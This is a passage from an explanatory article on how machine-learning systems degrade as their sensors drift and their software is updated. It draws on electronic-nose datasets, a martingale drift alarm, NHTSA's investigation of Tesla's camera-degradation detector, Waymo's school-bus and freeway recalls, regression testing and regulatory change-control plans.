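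A simple classifier identified the correct gas 94.3% of the time from the first tenth of a second of a recording, about 20 seconds before any gas was released. The standard correction, subtracting each sensor's starting value, reduced accuracy to chance at the start of the recording. Five seconds later, still before the release, accuracy was again clearly above chance because the drift within a recording also differed from block to block.

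Dennler's team then selected three gases recorded close together, left out the sensor that drifted most, and subtracted the starting values. Accuracy stayed near chance (33%) until the gas arrived, then rose to just over 60%. At least 17 publications had used the full dataset to test gas recognition, and their results probably overstate accuracy. Jordi Fonollosa, one of the dataset's creators, co-authored the criticism.

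This criticism concerns the wind-tunnel data and does not automatically apply to the three-year dataset of 2012. According to Fonollosa and colleagues, the 2012 experiment injected the gases in random order. Outsiders cannot easily confirm this, because the public files contain only features computed from each recording, not the measurement times. The original description of the wind-tunnel experiment also mentioned a random order.

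Dennler and colleagues recommend measuring a reference gas at short intervals, randomizing the order of the gases, and publishing the exact time, temperature and humidity of each recording. A newer dataset follows only part of this advice. Wörner, Eimler and Pein-Hackelbusch (2025), in *Long-term drift behavior in metal oxide gas sensor arrays*, published raw, time-stamped data from a 62-sensor electronic nose over 12 months. They measured their samples in the same order every day to keep everything except the sensors' age constant. This makes days easier to compare, but it also makes a sample's place in the daily sequence a clue to its contents. The team warmed up the device for about 90 minutes each morning and flushed it between samples, which should weaken the clue but may not remove it.

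### How much is known about real ageing

Wörner and colleagues found only a few public datasets that capture long-term drift in gas sensors, most of them over ten years old. Researchers therefore keep using the 2012 data. *Feature Space Novelty Detection for Open-Set Recognition of Root-Pathogen Volatiles* (2026) used them to test methods for recognising unfamiliar smells. The method that scored best on the study's own acorn samples did not score best on the drifting sensors.

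*On the Temporal Stability of Analyte Recognition with an E-Nose* followed one electronic nose from 2009 to 2017. The device's resistance drifted for years before stabilising, and it also varied in yearly and daily cycles. An engineer who compared a reading from January with one from July could therefore mistake seasonal variation for ageing.

These results are of little use for predicting how fast a camera ages, because a camera does not react chemically with what it observes. Controlled experiments on cameras and lidar mostly simulate the damage. Han's team used laser scans with artificial rain, snow and noise, and the "degraded" aircraft camera that Hindy and colleagues tested was a simulated camera with random noise added to its images. Such experiments measure how sensitive a model is to a chosen defect, but they do not show how soon real cameras develop it, or what happens when a five-year-old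 camera has a scratched lens, a few dead pixels and a slight tilt at the same time.

A sensor can also stop working completely. Suppose a model that combines a camera with lidar finds 85% of distant cars, while a model trained on the camera alone finds 70%. If the lidar fails, the combined model may find far fewer than 70%, because it learned to rely on data that are now missing. Developers can reduce this dependence by blanking out one sensor's data at random during training. They should then test the model with each sensor missing, since a test with every sensor working doesn't measure how well the model performs after a failure.

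Hospitals face a similar problem when they replace a scanner or update the software that turns its measurements into images. The patients are the same, but the images may be smoother or have different contrast. Some of the tumour classifiers described earlier did no better than chance at a hospital that stained and photographed its samples differently. Technicians check scanners with a phantom, an object with known properties. On a CT scanner, for instance, water should read zero. A phantom can confirm that the scale is right, but a model might still miss small tumours in the smoother images, and testing for that requires labelled scans made after the change.

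### Self-checks and comparisons between sensors

The simplest maintenance checks run inside the sensor. A camera can flag a pixel whose value never changes, and a lidar can measure the strength of its own pulses. These checks catch broken parts, but a camera with a thin film of dirt on the lens may still pass.

Comparing sensors can reveal a small, lasting misalignment. Each time a car's camera and lidar both detect a traffic sign, the computer can record the difference between the two measured positions. If single differences scatter by 20 centimetres, the average of 100 independent ones scatters by only 2 centimetres, so a lasting offset of 10 centimetres would stand out. The offset does not show which sensor has moved, but a comparison with a third sensor or an accurate map can.

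Agreement between sensors is weaker evidence that their readings are correct when the sensors can all fail in the same way. The 2012 gas array had four copies of each of four sensor types. If one copy broke, its readings would differ from those of the other three, but if all four aged in the same way, their readings would still agree.

### A drift alarm, step by step

Detecting slow changes requires a statistical alarm. Hindy's team used the monitor from *Online Distribution Shift Detection via Recency Prediction* (Luo, Sinha and colleagues, 2022). For example, an aircraft's camera lens might slowly cloud over while each taxi run supplies one image.

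1. Engineers set aside some images from earlier runs.
2. After each new run, the computer pairs the new image with one of these and shuffles the two. A small neural network guesses which is newer.
3. The computer updates a running score. After $n$ guesses, of which $S_n$ were right, the score is

$$M_n=\frac{e^{S_n}}{\left(\frac{1+e}{2}\right)^n}.$$

4. If the score reaches 100, the monitor raises an alert. Otherwise the new image joins the network's training data, the network trains a little more, and the process repeats.

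The score starts at 1, and the formula multiplies it by 1.46 for each right guess and by 0.54 for each wrong one. If nine of the first ten guesses are right, the score is 16. Four more right guesses raise it to 75 and a fifth to 110, so the alert comes after the 15th run.

An example of 1,000 aircraft whose cameras have not changed shows why false alerts are rare. The network can only guess, and the average of 1.46 and 0.54 is 1, so the fleet's scores add up to about 1,000 however long it flies. If each score stops changing once it reaches 100, then on average at most ten aircraft can reach 100, because the scores of more than ten would add up to over 1,000. The probability of a false alert is therefore at most 1% for each aircraft, over any number of runs. A score whose expected next value equals its present one is called a martingale.

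The alarm may miss a real change. With these multipliers, the score tends to grow only if the network is right more than 62% of the time. If the lens has clouded so slightly that the network is right only 60% of the time, the alarm may never go off. Multipliers closer to 1, about 1.10 and 0.90, would let the score grow in that case, but it would take roughly 300 runs to reach 100.

The alarm also responds to harmless changes. In autumn, for example, the network could recognise newer images by the colour of the grass beside the runway. Hindy's team handled this by running one monitor on the images and another on the aircraft's estimated deviations from the centreline. When they added noise to the images, the image monitor raised an alert after an average of 16 samples and the deviation monitor after 26. At a new airport the order reversed, with the deviation monitor responding after 16 samples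 and the image monitor after 23. The first monitor to respond determines the diagnosis, which was correct in every trial of these two changes. A third monitor, built to recognise changes in brightness, responded first in only 89% of the trials in which the brightness changed. In the rest, the monitor for sensor damage responded first.

Luo and colleagues designed the method for gradual changes and for tasks that a machine repeats many times. It does not help with a splash of mud mid-run, which the car has to detect immediately.

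### Recalibrating, replacing or retraining

Recalibration compares a sensor's readings with a known reference, which can be a gas of known concentration or, for a camera in a workshop, a board with a printed pattern. Suppose a gas sensor reads 5 in clean air and 85 in a reference gas at 100 parts per million. If its response is a straight line, its reading now rises by 0.8 for each part per million, and a later reading of 45 means (45 − 5)/0.8 = 50 parts per million. But a correction made with one gas may not work for another. Sun, Sun and Yan (2022), in *Cross-Domain Active Learning for Electronic Nose Drift Compensation*, describe drift in these sensors as irregular, unpredictable and different for each gas.

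Choosing the wrong repair can be almost as bad as doing nothing. Hindy and colleagues measured the mean squared error of the aircraft's estimated position and heading after different repairs. The error was 0.17 before anything changed.

| What changed | No repair | Retraining on all data equally | Retraining with more weight on recent data | New camera |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera became noisy | 0.885 | 0.549 | 0.428 | 0.175 |
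| Aircraft moved to a new airport | 0.771 | 0.430 | 0.225 | 0.759 |

The figure of 0.175 makes replacement look better than it would be in practice, because the simulation represented a new camera by removing the added noise. A real replacement would differ slightly from the camera that supplied the training data, and this difference could cause a small distribution shift.

The team also compared repairs triggered by an alarm with servicing at fixed intervals. When changes occurred about once in 100 iterations and the aircraft had a full service every 50, the average error was lower with the fixed schedule (0.248 against 0.281). But the aircraft crashed 3.8 times per 1,000 iterations under the schedule and never with the alarm, so average error was again a poor guide to safety. A change just after a service could cause a crash within 45 iterations, before the next service was due. An operator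 would want both, since an alarm can miss slow wear that a mechanic would see.

Retraining requires correctly labelled data from the changed sensor, and labelling is expensive. Sun's team chose which samples to label by combining how much a committee of classifiers disagreed about a sample with how far the sample lay from the old data. The distance measure helps find samples that the classifiers confidently misclassify, which disagreement alone would miss.

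Researchers have also tried to predict drift from its past course, which helps but does not replace fresh measurements. *Using context to adapt to sensor drift* (2020) trained a network on the sequence of earlier gas batches and tested it on the next one. On average it was more accurate than a similar network without this history, and the benefit was larger in later batches, but it still needed labelled samples from the earlier periods. Schaller's AutoML-DC, which used the early batches to prepare for drift in the later ones, scored 0.76, while a classifier given examples from every period scored 0.99.

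### Models that adapt themselves in use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model during operation without any labels. A common form updates the averages that many networks use to rescale their internal values,

$$\hat a = \frac{a-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the average of a value $a$ and $\sigma$ its typical spread. Suppose that in training a value averaged 10 with a spread of 2, so that a pedestrian who produced a 14 got a rescaled value of 2. A dirty lens halves everything, and the same pedestrian now produces a 7. With the old averages the result is (7 − 10)/2 = −1.5, which suggests that no one is there. With the new averages it is (7 − 5)/1 = 2, as before.

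The method fails when the averages change for another reason. If the car turns into a crowded shopping street, values that respond to pedestrians rise, and subtracting the new average removes part of the evidence for the pedestrians. An average over only a few images is also unreliable.

Another form adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions more confident. A 60% probability of "pedestrian" moves towards 100%, which helps if the prediction is right but reinforces the mistake if it is wrong. In the extreme case, the model can collapse into labelling every pixel "road" with complete confidence, because doing so also minimises its uncertainty. Developers can reduce these risks by adjusting only a few parameters, skipping images on which the model is very unsure, and regularly resetting the model to its original version.

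The gains from adaptation can be modest. The Boston driving model that adapted itself to Singapore avoided less than half of the additional collisions. Adaptation also complicates the safety case, because the model on the road is no longer exactly the one that passed the tests, and two cars with the same software may start to behave differently.

Adaptation can also hide a worsening fault. Luo and colleagues note that well-engineered systems often compensate for errors until they become too large. They compare a gradual shift to a bolt that slowly loosens but works until it falls out. A drift alarm should therefore use uncorrected sensor data.

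### The delay before correct answers arrive

The surest way to detect a decline in a model's performance is to compare its answers with the correct ones, but the correct answers are often unavailable during operation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, a review of 136 works by Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025), describes tracking changes in the model's inputs and predictions as a common substitute. This can raise false alarms and also miss real faults. A sunny week changes the images but may do no harm, while a lidar misaligned by one degree produces ordinary-looking scans with every object in the wrong place.

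The time it takes to learn the correct answer depends on the application. A biopsy may confirm or refute a tumour within weeks, but if doctors mainly order biopsies for patients the model flags, they will learn little about the tumours it misses. If the model in a car misses a pedestrian who steps back in time, people might never find out about the error.

A manufacturer can pay people to label a random sample of recordings. Suppose a worn lens doubles the error rate from 1% to 2%. With 100 labelled images a month, the expected number of errors rises from one to two, which no one would notice. With 1,000, it rises from 10 to 20. A healthy camera would produce 20 errors in fewer than one month in 200, so the increase would be noticeable, but only after the car has driven for a month with the worn lens.

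### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented case of sensor trouble in cars on the road involves temporary loss of visibility rather than ageing. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver is supposed to supervise. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating since October 2024 whether FSD can detect when its cameras no longer provide a clear enough view.

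In mid-2021 Tesla began to switch from combining cameras with radar to using cameras alone, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the closing summary of the investigation's first stage, states that Tesla developed a degradation detection system during this change and sent it to new and existing cars as a software update. The system is meant to recognise when glare, fog or dust has impaired the cameras and to warn the driver.

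On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD was in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the degradation detector the next day. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2024, based on four reported crashes. By March 2026 it had identified nine, including the fatal one and another that caused an injury.

In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the crash. At 100 km/h a car covers 28 metres in one second, so a warning that late is of little use to a driver who has been relying on the system. NHTSA found more crashes in similar surroundings in Tesla's responses, and in each of them FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The perception model and the monitor meant to catch its failures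 both failed in the same conditions.

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the updated detector "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time. This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented those three, and Tesla did not expect it to have any effect on the other six.

Nine may also be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling prevented it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Calculating a crash rate would also require the distance that the cars drove with FSD in poor visibility. The documents do not compare FSD with human drivers in the same fog or glare.

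On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which examines a suspected defect in more depth. The first stage covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. The new one covers about 3.2 million, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item based on a report by the American site Electrek.

Tesla said in an April 2025 earnings call that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the loss of camera performance in glare. Nearly a year later, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had introduced the technique or which cars had it. In reply to a post about FSD's difficulties in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the system "can operate in all conditions". However, Tesla states in a footnote on its website that drivers must actively supervise the system and that it does not make the car autonomous.

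NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, asked Tesla whether 15 such public statements were accurate. Most of its 24 requests are technical, and they cover much of what an engineer would need to judge a monitor of this kind:

- how many images of fog, glare and airborne dust the training, validation and test data contained;
- how often the detector was right, missed impaired visibility or raised a false alarm, and where Tesla set its threshold;
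- how much time passed between the appearance of an obstruction, its detection and the warning;
- which conditions the system cannot recognise at all;
- how far the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

NHTSA also asked about changes Tesla had made to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether they had caused the system to miss more real hazards. In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA requested the studies behind that decision. Without the chime, a driver looking away from the screen will not notice the alert, though a quieter alert might make sense if false alarms were annoying drivers.

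NHTSA also asked for emails, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal Tesla document that the company had handed over during the first stage. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. The title suggests that someone at Tesla saw a benefit in radar, but it does not show that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes. NHTSA gave Tesla until 12 August 2026 to answer, with fines of up to $27,874 a day if it failed to.

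## Whether repairing rare failures one at a time makes a system safe

A robotaxi company can send a software repair to every car in its fleet, whereas a driver who learns from a mistake improves only their own driving. Rare failures might therefore disappear as engineers find and fix them. In the InsideEVs column *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, Hogan sees "a million more what-ifs" in how cars deal with police and other people on the road, but he expects engineers to solve them as they come, "recall by recall."

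This approach makes a system safe only if four things are true:

1. Failures fall into few enough types for engineers to find them all.
2. Each repair removes its type of failure.
3. Repairs do not cause new failures.
4. The roads and the fleet do not change faster than the engineers can make repairs.

Waymo's record is an unusually well-documented test of repairing failures one at a time, because US manufacturers must report safety defects to the road-safety regulator NHTSA, which publishes the reports. The explanations in Waymo's reports are the company's own.

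### A new prediction method and an old rule

Waymo's cars follow a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo describes how this rule came to conflict with the requirement to wait for a stopped school bus. A software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car stopping for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

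This is a regression, a case that an earlier version handled correctly but an updated version does not. The rule had existed for some time without causing this behaviour, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. Each part could have passed when tested separately.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then passed it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and all affected cars had it by 17 November, 56 days after the first known case. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) gives the distance driven with Waymo's system as about two million miles a week, or 16 million miles in 56 days. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and knew of no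 collisions.

The recall of 3,067 vehicles in December documented a repair that Waymo had already made. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its fixes were sufficient and declined a request from authorities in Texas to suspend service in school districts.

Waymo's cars continued to pass school buses after the repair. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, describes a case in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The repair had changed the car's priorities, but this time the car passed the bus because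 the assistant gave it the wrong answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus violations. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the total number of incidents is confidential, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

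The fix could have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks before the fix was complete and 30 in the next 30 weeks of school. Then 60% came after the fix, but the weekly rate fell from 2.2 to 1. The fleet also grew during this time, so the rate per mile would have fallen further. Even on these favourable assumptions, the fix did not eliminate the failure.

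### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo tried more than once to stop its cars from entering closed freeway lanes. The table combines the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) with news reports of the autumn incidents.

| Date in 2026 | Incidents | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | Six, in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones in Phoenix | Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars recognised and responded to closures |
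| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, updated their software from 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight in closed lanes | Waymo reportedly released another update on 6 November |
| 9 November | Three more in closed lanes | California banned Waymo from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo later suspended freeway service nationwide |

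*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) is the source for the autumn counts and reports that none of the 11 incidents caused a collision or injury. The 6 November date for the software update is less certain because it comes from a news summary, AiSeek's *Waymo recalls nearly 4,500 robotaxis, suspends U.S. highway service after regulatory ban* (2026). If that date is right, three cars entered closed lanes three days after an update meant to make such incidents less common.

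When California banned Waymo's cars from freeways, its Department of Motor Vehicles cited "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones", according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*. The ban also followed an incident in which a Waymo car tried to overtake police during a traffic break. Hogan explains that in a traffic break, patrol cars zigzag slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. The Waymo car briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way. Waymo must show that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions before they return to California's freeways, according to Paoletto (2026) in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

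People outside the company would need the number of freeway miles driven in each period to tell whether the failure rate fell after June. The repairs may have worked only for the exact situations that prompted them. A sign at a ramp, a row of cones and a moving police car can all close a lane, but they look very different. Similarly, the Go programs that learned to defend against one kind of ring then lost to slightly different rings.

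The incidents were also clustered. Five of the six in Phoenix happened on one day, and all seven in May happened on a single day. The failures were not independent, because the cars share their software, and they show how quickly one fault can affect many cars.

### Failures after the car had recognised the hazard

More training images would probably not have prevented several of these failures, because the car had already detected what mattered. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a 40 mph road. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove on.

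In November 2026, Waymo recalled 4,488 vehicles with software older than an update of 17 September. The vehicles could stop correctly at a police officer's hand signal but then fail to stay stopped, according to 界面's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news item. A recall over closed freeway lanes, filed the same day, also covered 4,488 vehicles.

| Failure | What the car did correctly | What went wrong |
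|---|---|---|
| School buses, autumn 2025 | Slowed or stopped for the bus | The rule against blocking priority vehicles overrode the duty to wait |
| School bus, 12 January 2026 | Stopped and asked for help | The remote assistant gave the wrong answer |
| Flooded road | Detected the water and slowed | It did not stop |
| Ramp closures in Phoenix | – | It did not recognise the closure signs |
| Lane closures in the Bay Area | Not clear | It gave priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both |
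| Police hand signals | Stopped at the signal | It did not stay stopped |

Only the Phoenix incidents were clearly failures of recognition. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs might not have helped with the flood, because the car had already identified the danger and slowed down. Data coverage still matters for decisions, but the data need to cover sequences of events and combinations of rules. For example, a test set could contain thousands of pictures of school buses but no scene in which the car waits long enough to conclude that it is in the way.

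The table also shows why it is hard to count types of failure. Failing to wait for a school bus and failing to wait for a police officer could count as two types or as one, "leaving before being released". The faults may have unrelated causes, but an engineer who grouped them would have tested police signals soon after finding the school-bus fault, whereas one who thought the fault was only about buses would have had no reason to run that test.

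Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports that earlier recalls concerned towed vehicles and objects resembling poles. This variety is only weak evidence of a heavy tail of rare failures, because companies usually file a recall when they find a new defect. A list of recalls will therefore contain mostly new types of defect, even if a few familiar ones cause most of the failures on the road.

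### Narrowing the operating domain

Waymo first responded to the flood by limiting where and when its cars could drive, known as their operational design domain (ODD). On the day of the incident, it used weather controls and map changes to keep them away from faster roads at risk of flooding. It was still developing a permanent repair when it reported the defect in May. The freeway suspension in November also restricted the ODD.

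A restriction can take effect within hours because engineers do not need to know why the car failed. It also protects against related, undiscovered failures. A car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane, whether cones, signs or police cars mark the closure. But passengers lose part of the service, and the restriction works only if the company can tell where the danger is. The company can exclude all freeways, but to keep cars off flooded roads it has to predict which roads will flood.

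The company also has to lift restrictions eventually to offer the full service. Waymo returned to freeways after the restrictions in April and again after those in May, and the incidents resumed. Each return relied on the latest repair having removed the problem.

### A growing fleet

Waymo recalled 3,067 driverless vehicles in December 2025 and 4,488 in November 2026, an increase of 46% in under a year. During that period it was also extending its public service to freeways, which it had opened to passengers only in November 2025. According to reports in October 2026, it planned to have 20,000 cars by the end of 2027.

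If each car drives as far as before and fails equally often per mile, a fleet of 20,000 will have about 4.5 times as many failures as one of 4,488. Engineers would have to reduce the failure rate by 78% to keep the number of failures constant. A larger fleet also encounters rare failures sooner, because it drives more miles each week. Whether growth helps depends on how quickly the company repairs those failures successfully. Expanding into new cities and onto new kinds of road also adds situations that the earlier miles did not include.

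### How a low crash rate and repeated failures can both be true

Waymo says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, and Rivers repeats the figure. Waymo calculated it, so it is not an independent assessment. Such figures are based on many miles of driving. NHTSA reported that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025. At two million miles a week, it would have reached about 240 million by mid-November 2026, and the total is probably higher because the fleet has grown.

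Such an average can be correct even if the cars handle some rare situations worse than people do. The following invented figures cover the distance in which human drivers would have 100 serious crashes.

| Situation | Serious crashes, human drivers | Serious crashes, automated cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary driving | 99 | 3 |
| Closed lanes, floods and other rare situations | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 100 | 5 |

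The automated cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers overall but twice as many in rare situations. Most human crashes happen in ordinary traffic, where a computer is never drunk, tired or distracted. Good performance there lowers the overall crash rate far more than the rare situations can raise it.

Most rare failures also do not cause a crash. If one in 100 incidents like the 24 in the freeway table led to a serious crash, the expected number of crashes among those 24 would be 0.24, with a 79% chance of none. The problem would hardly show in the crash rate until the cars had made the same mistake many more times.

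Human drivers also make some of these errors. Besides the Waymo car, five other vehicles passed the stopped bus in Austin on 12 January. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall in December 2025. Automated cars might therefore illegally pass school buses less often than people do and still have a defect that needs repair.

The total number of crashes is the more useful measure for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis. A ban could increase injuries if passengers switched to human drivers with a higher crash rate. But for a construction crew on a freeway, what matters is how often cars enter closed lanes, because fewer crashes elsewhere do not protect them. An average from city streets may also be a poor guide to the risk on freeways, where crashes happen at higher speeds.

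### Finding what an update breaks

The lifecycle described by Ashmore and colleagues treats updating as part of deployment, and an updated model starts with new data that need checking. In practice, developers look for regressions by running every new version on a regression test set, a collection of cases that earlier versions handled correctly or that engineers have repaired. They should count the cases that the update newly gets wrong:

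$$r=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\bigl[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\bigr],$$

where $f_{\text{old}}$ and $f_{\text{new}}$ are the two versions, $x_i$ is a test case and $y_i$ its right answer. Suppose an update raises accuracy on 10,000 cases from 95% to 96%. It may have corrected 100 cases and broken none, or corrected 300 and broken 200. The accuracy is the same in both cases, but in the second $r$ is 2%, and the 200 broken cases may include pedestrians.

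Retraining or compressing a network is likely to cause some regressions, because individual answers can change even when average accuracy hardly does. Hooker and colleagues found this with compressed networks.

A regression test set protects only the behaviour it tests. If Waymo had built its set only from past failures, Waymo would have had no reason to include a test for the school-bus fault, because the earlier software did not have it. Developers also need to test things that have always worked, such as waiting for a bus for as long as its lights flash. Since the fault arose from two parts of the software acting together, such a test would have to run the whole system and let the scene continue after the car had stopped.

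### Shadow running and staged release

In shadow running, the new software receives live sensor data and plans what it would do, while the old software or a person drives. Engineers then examine where the two disagree. This could catch a fault like the school-bus one, because the old version would stay stopped while the new one planned to leave. Shadow running is less informative about what would happen if the car followed the new plan, because other road users respond to the car's real movements and not to the plan.

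Important disagreements between the versions are hard to find. Waymo's 12 citations occurred between 25 September and 14 November 2025, which at two million miles a week is about one per 1.2 million miles, although there were probably more incidents than citations. If the whole fleet ran the new version in the background for two weeks, engineers could expect three or four such events at the citation rate. If the versions also disagreed about something harmless every 100 miles, those events would be mixed in with 40,000 harmless ones. Engineers could search for disagreements near school buses, but only if they already suspected a problem there.

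In a staged release, a company gives an update to a few cars first and stops if something goes wrong. This limits how many cars a fault can affect, but it does little to reveal rare faults. If 5% of the fleet had run the August software for a week, those cars would have driven about 100,000 miles, with an 8% chance of at least one citation. A 95% chance would have required about 3.6 million miles, or 36 weeks at that scale. The actual release took several weeks to reach most of the fleet, and Waymo knows of no case before 22 September.

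The November fix went through validation and a staged release over 12 days, but later incidents showed that neither guaranteed the cars would stop passing school buses. The recall reports describe only the failures that got through Waymo's controls. They do not include the number of dangerous updates the controls stopped, so we cannot calculate the controls' success rate from them.

### Approving changes in advance

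Medical regulators face the same problem when a manufacturer wants to retrain a diagnostic model. In the United States, a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A law passed in 2022 allows the FDA to authorise planned changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance, the plan contains three parts:

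- a description of the changes that the manufacturer intends to make;
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and releasing each update, including the results it must achieve;
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might affect one another.

For example, the maker of a tumour detector could plan to retrain it for a new scanner. The protocol might require the updated model to find at least 90% of tumours in a separate test set from that scanner and to perform no worse on images from the old scanner. The maker could not release an update under the plan if it failed either test.

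The manufacturer sets the pass mark before seeing the results, so it has less room to excuse a disappointing one. The plan also lets hospitals receive improvements sooner. But someone has to foresee the relevant risks. A car company would list a better method for predicting what other road users will do as a planned change, for example, but a test of prediction accuracy alone would have missed its effect on the rule about blocking buses. When the FDA authorises a plan, it accepts the procedure without establishing that updates made under it will cause fewer failures.

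### Monitoring after sale

Since tests before release miss rare faults, manufacturers also have to look for failures in service. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how the systems perform throughout their lifetime. EU medical-device law imposes its own monitoring duties. In the United States, carmakers must report safety defects, and NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles.

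Crash reports are of limited use for failures that do not end in a crash. NHTSA's investigation into a Waymo car that struck a child near a California school in January 2026 began with a mandatory crash report, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). But the school-bus investigation began with a media report about a car in Atlanta. By the time NHTSA opened it on 17 October 2025, Waymo's own monitoring had already detected a case. NHTSA thought there had very likely been others, given how far the fleet had driven.

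After a recall, US manufacturers have to report how many of the recalled vehicles they have repaired. This is useful when owners must bring their cars to a garage, but Waymo owns its fleet and had updated every affected car before it filed the school-bus recall. Its 100% completion rate therefore didn't show whether the new software made the cars stop for school buses.

Monitoring would be more informative if companies also reported failures that didn't cause a crash, and how often the cars met the situation. Ten illegal passes in 1,000 encounters with stopped buses would be a failure rate 100 times higher than ten in 100,000. Companies would still have to recognise the failures in their own data, which Tesla told NHTSA it could not do uniformly for crashes in poor visibility. In the January incident, investigators did not have to rely on Waymo's recordings because the school bus had cameras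 that record vehicles passing its stop arms, but there may be no such camera nearby when a car leaves too soon after a police officer's signal.
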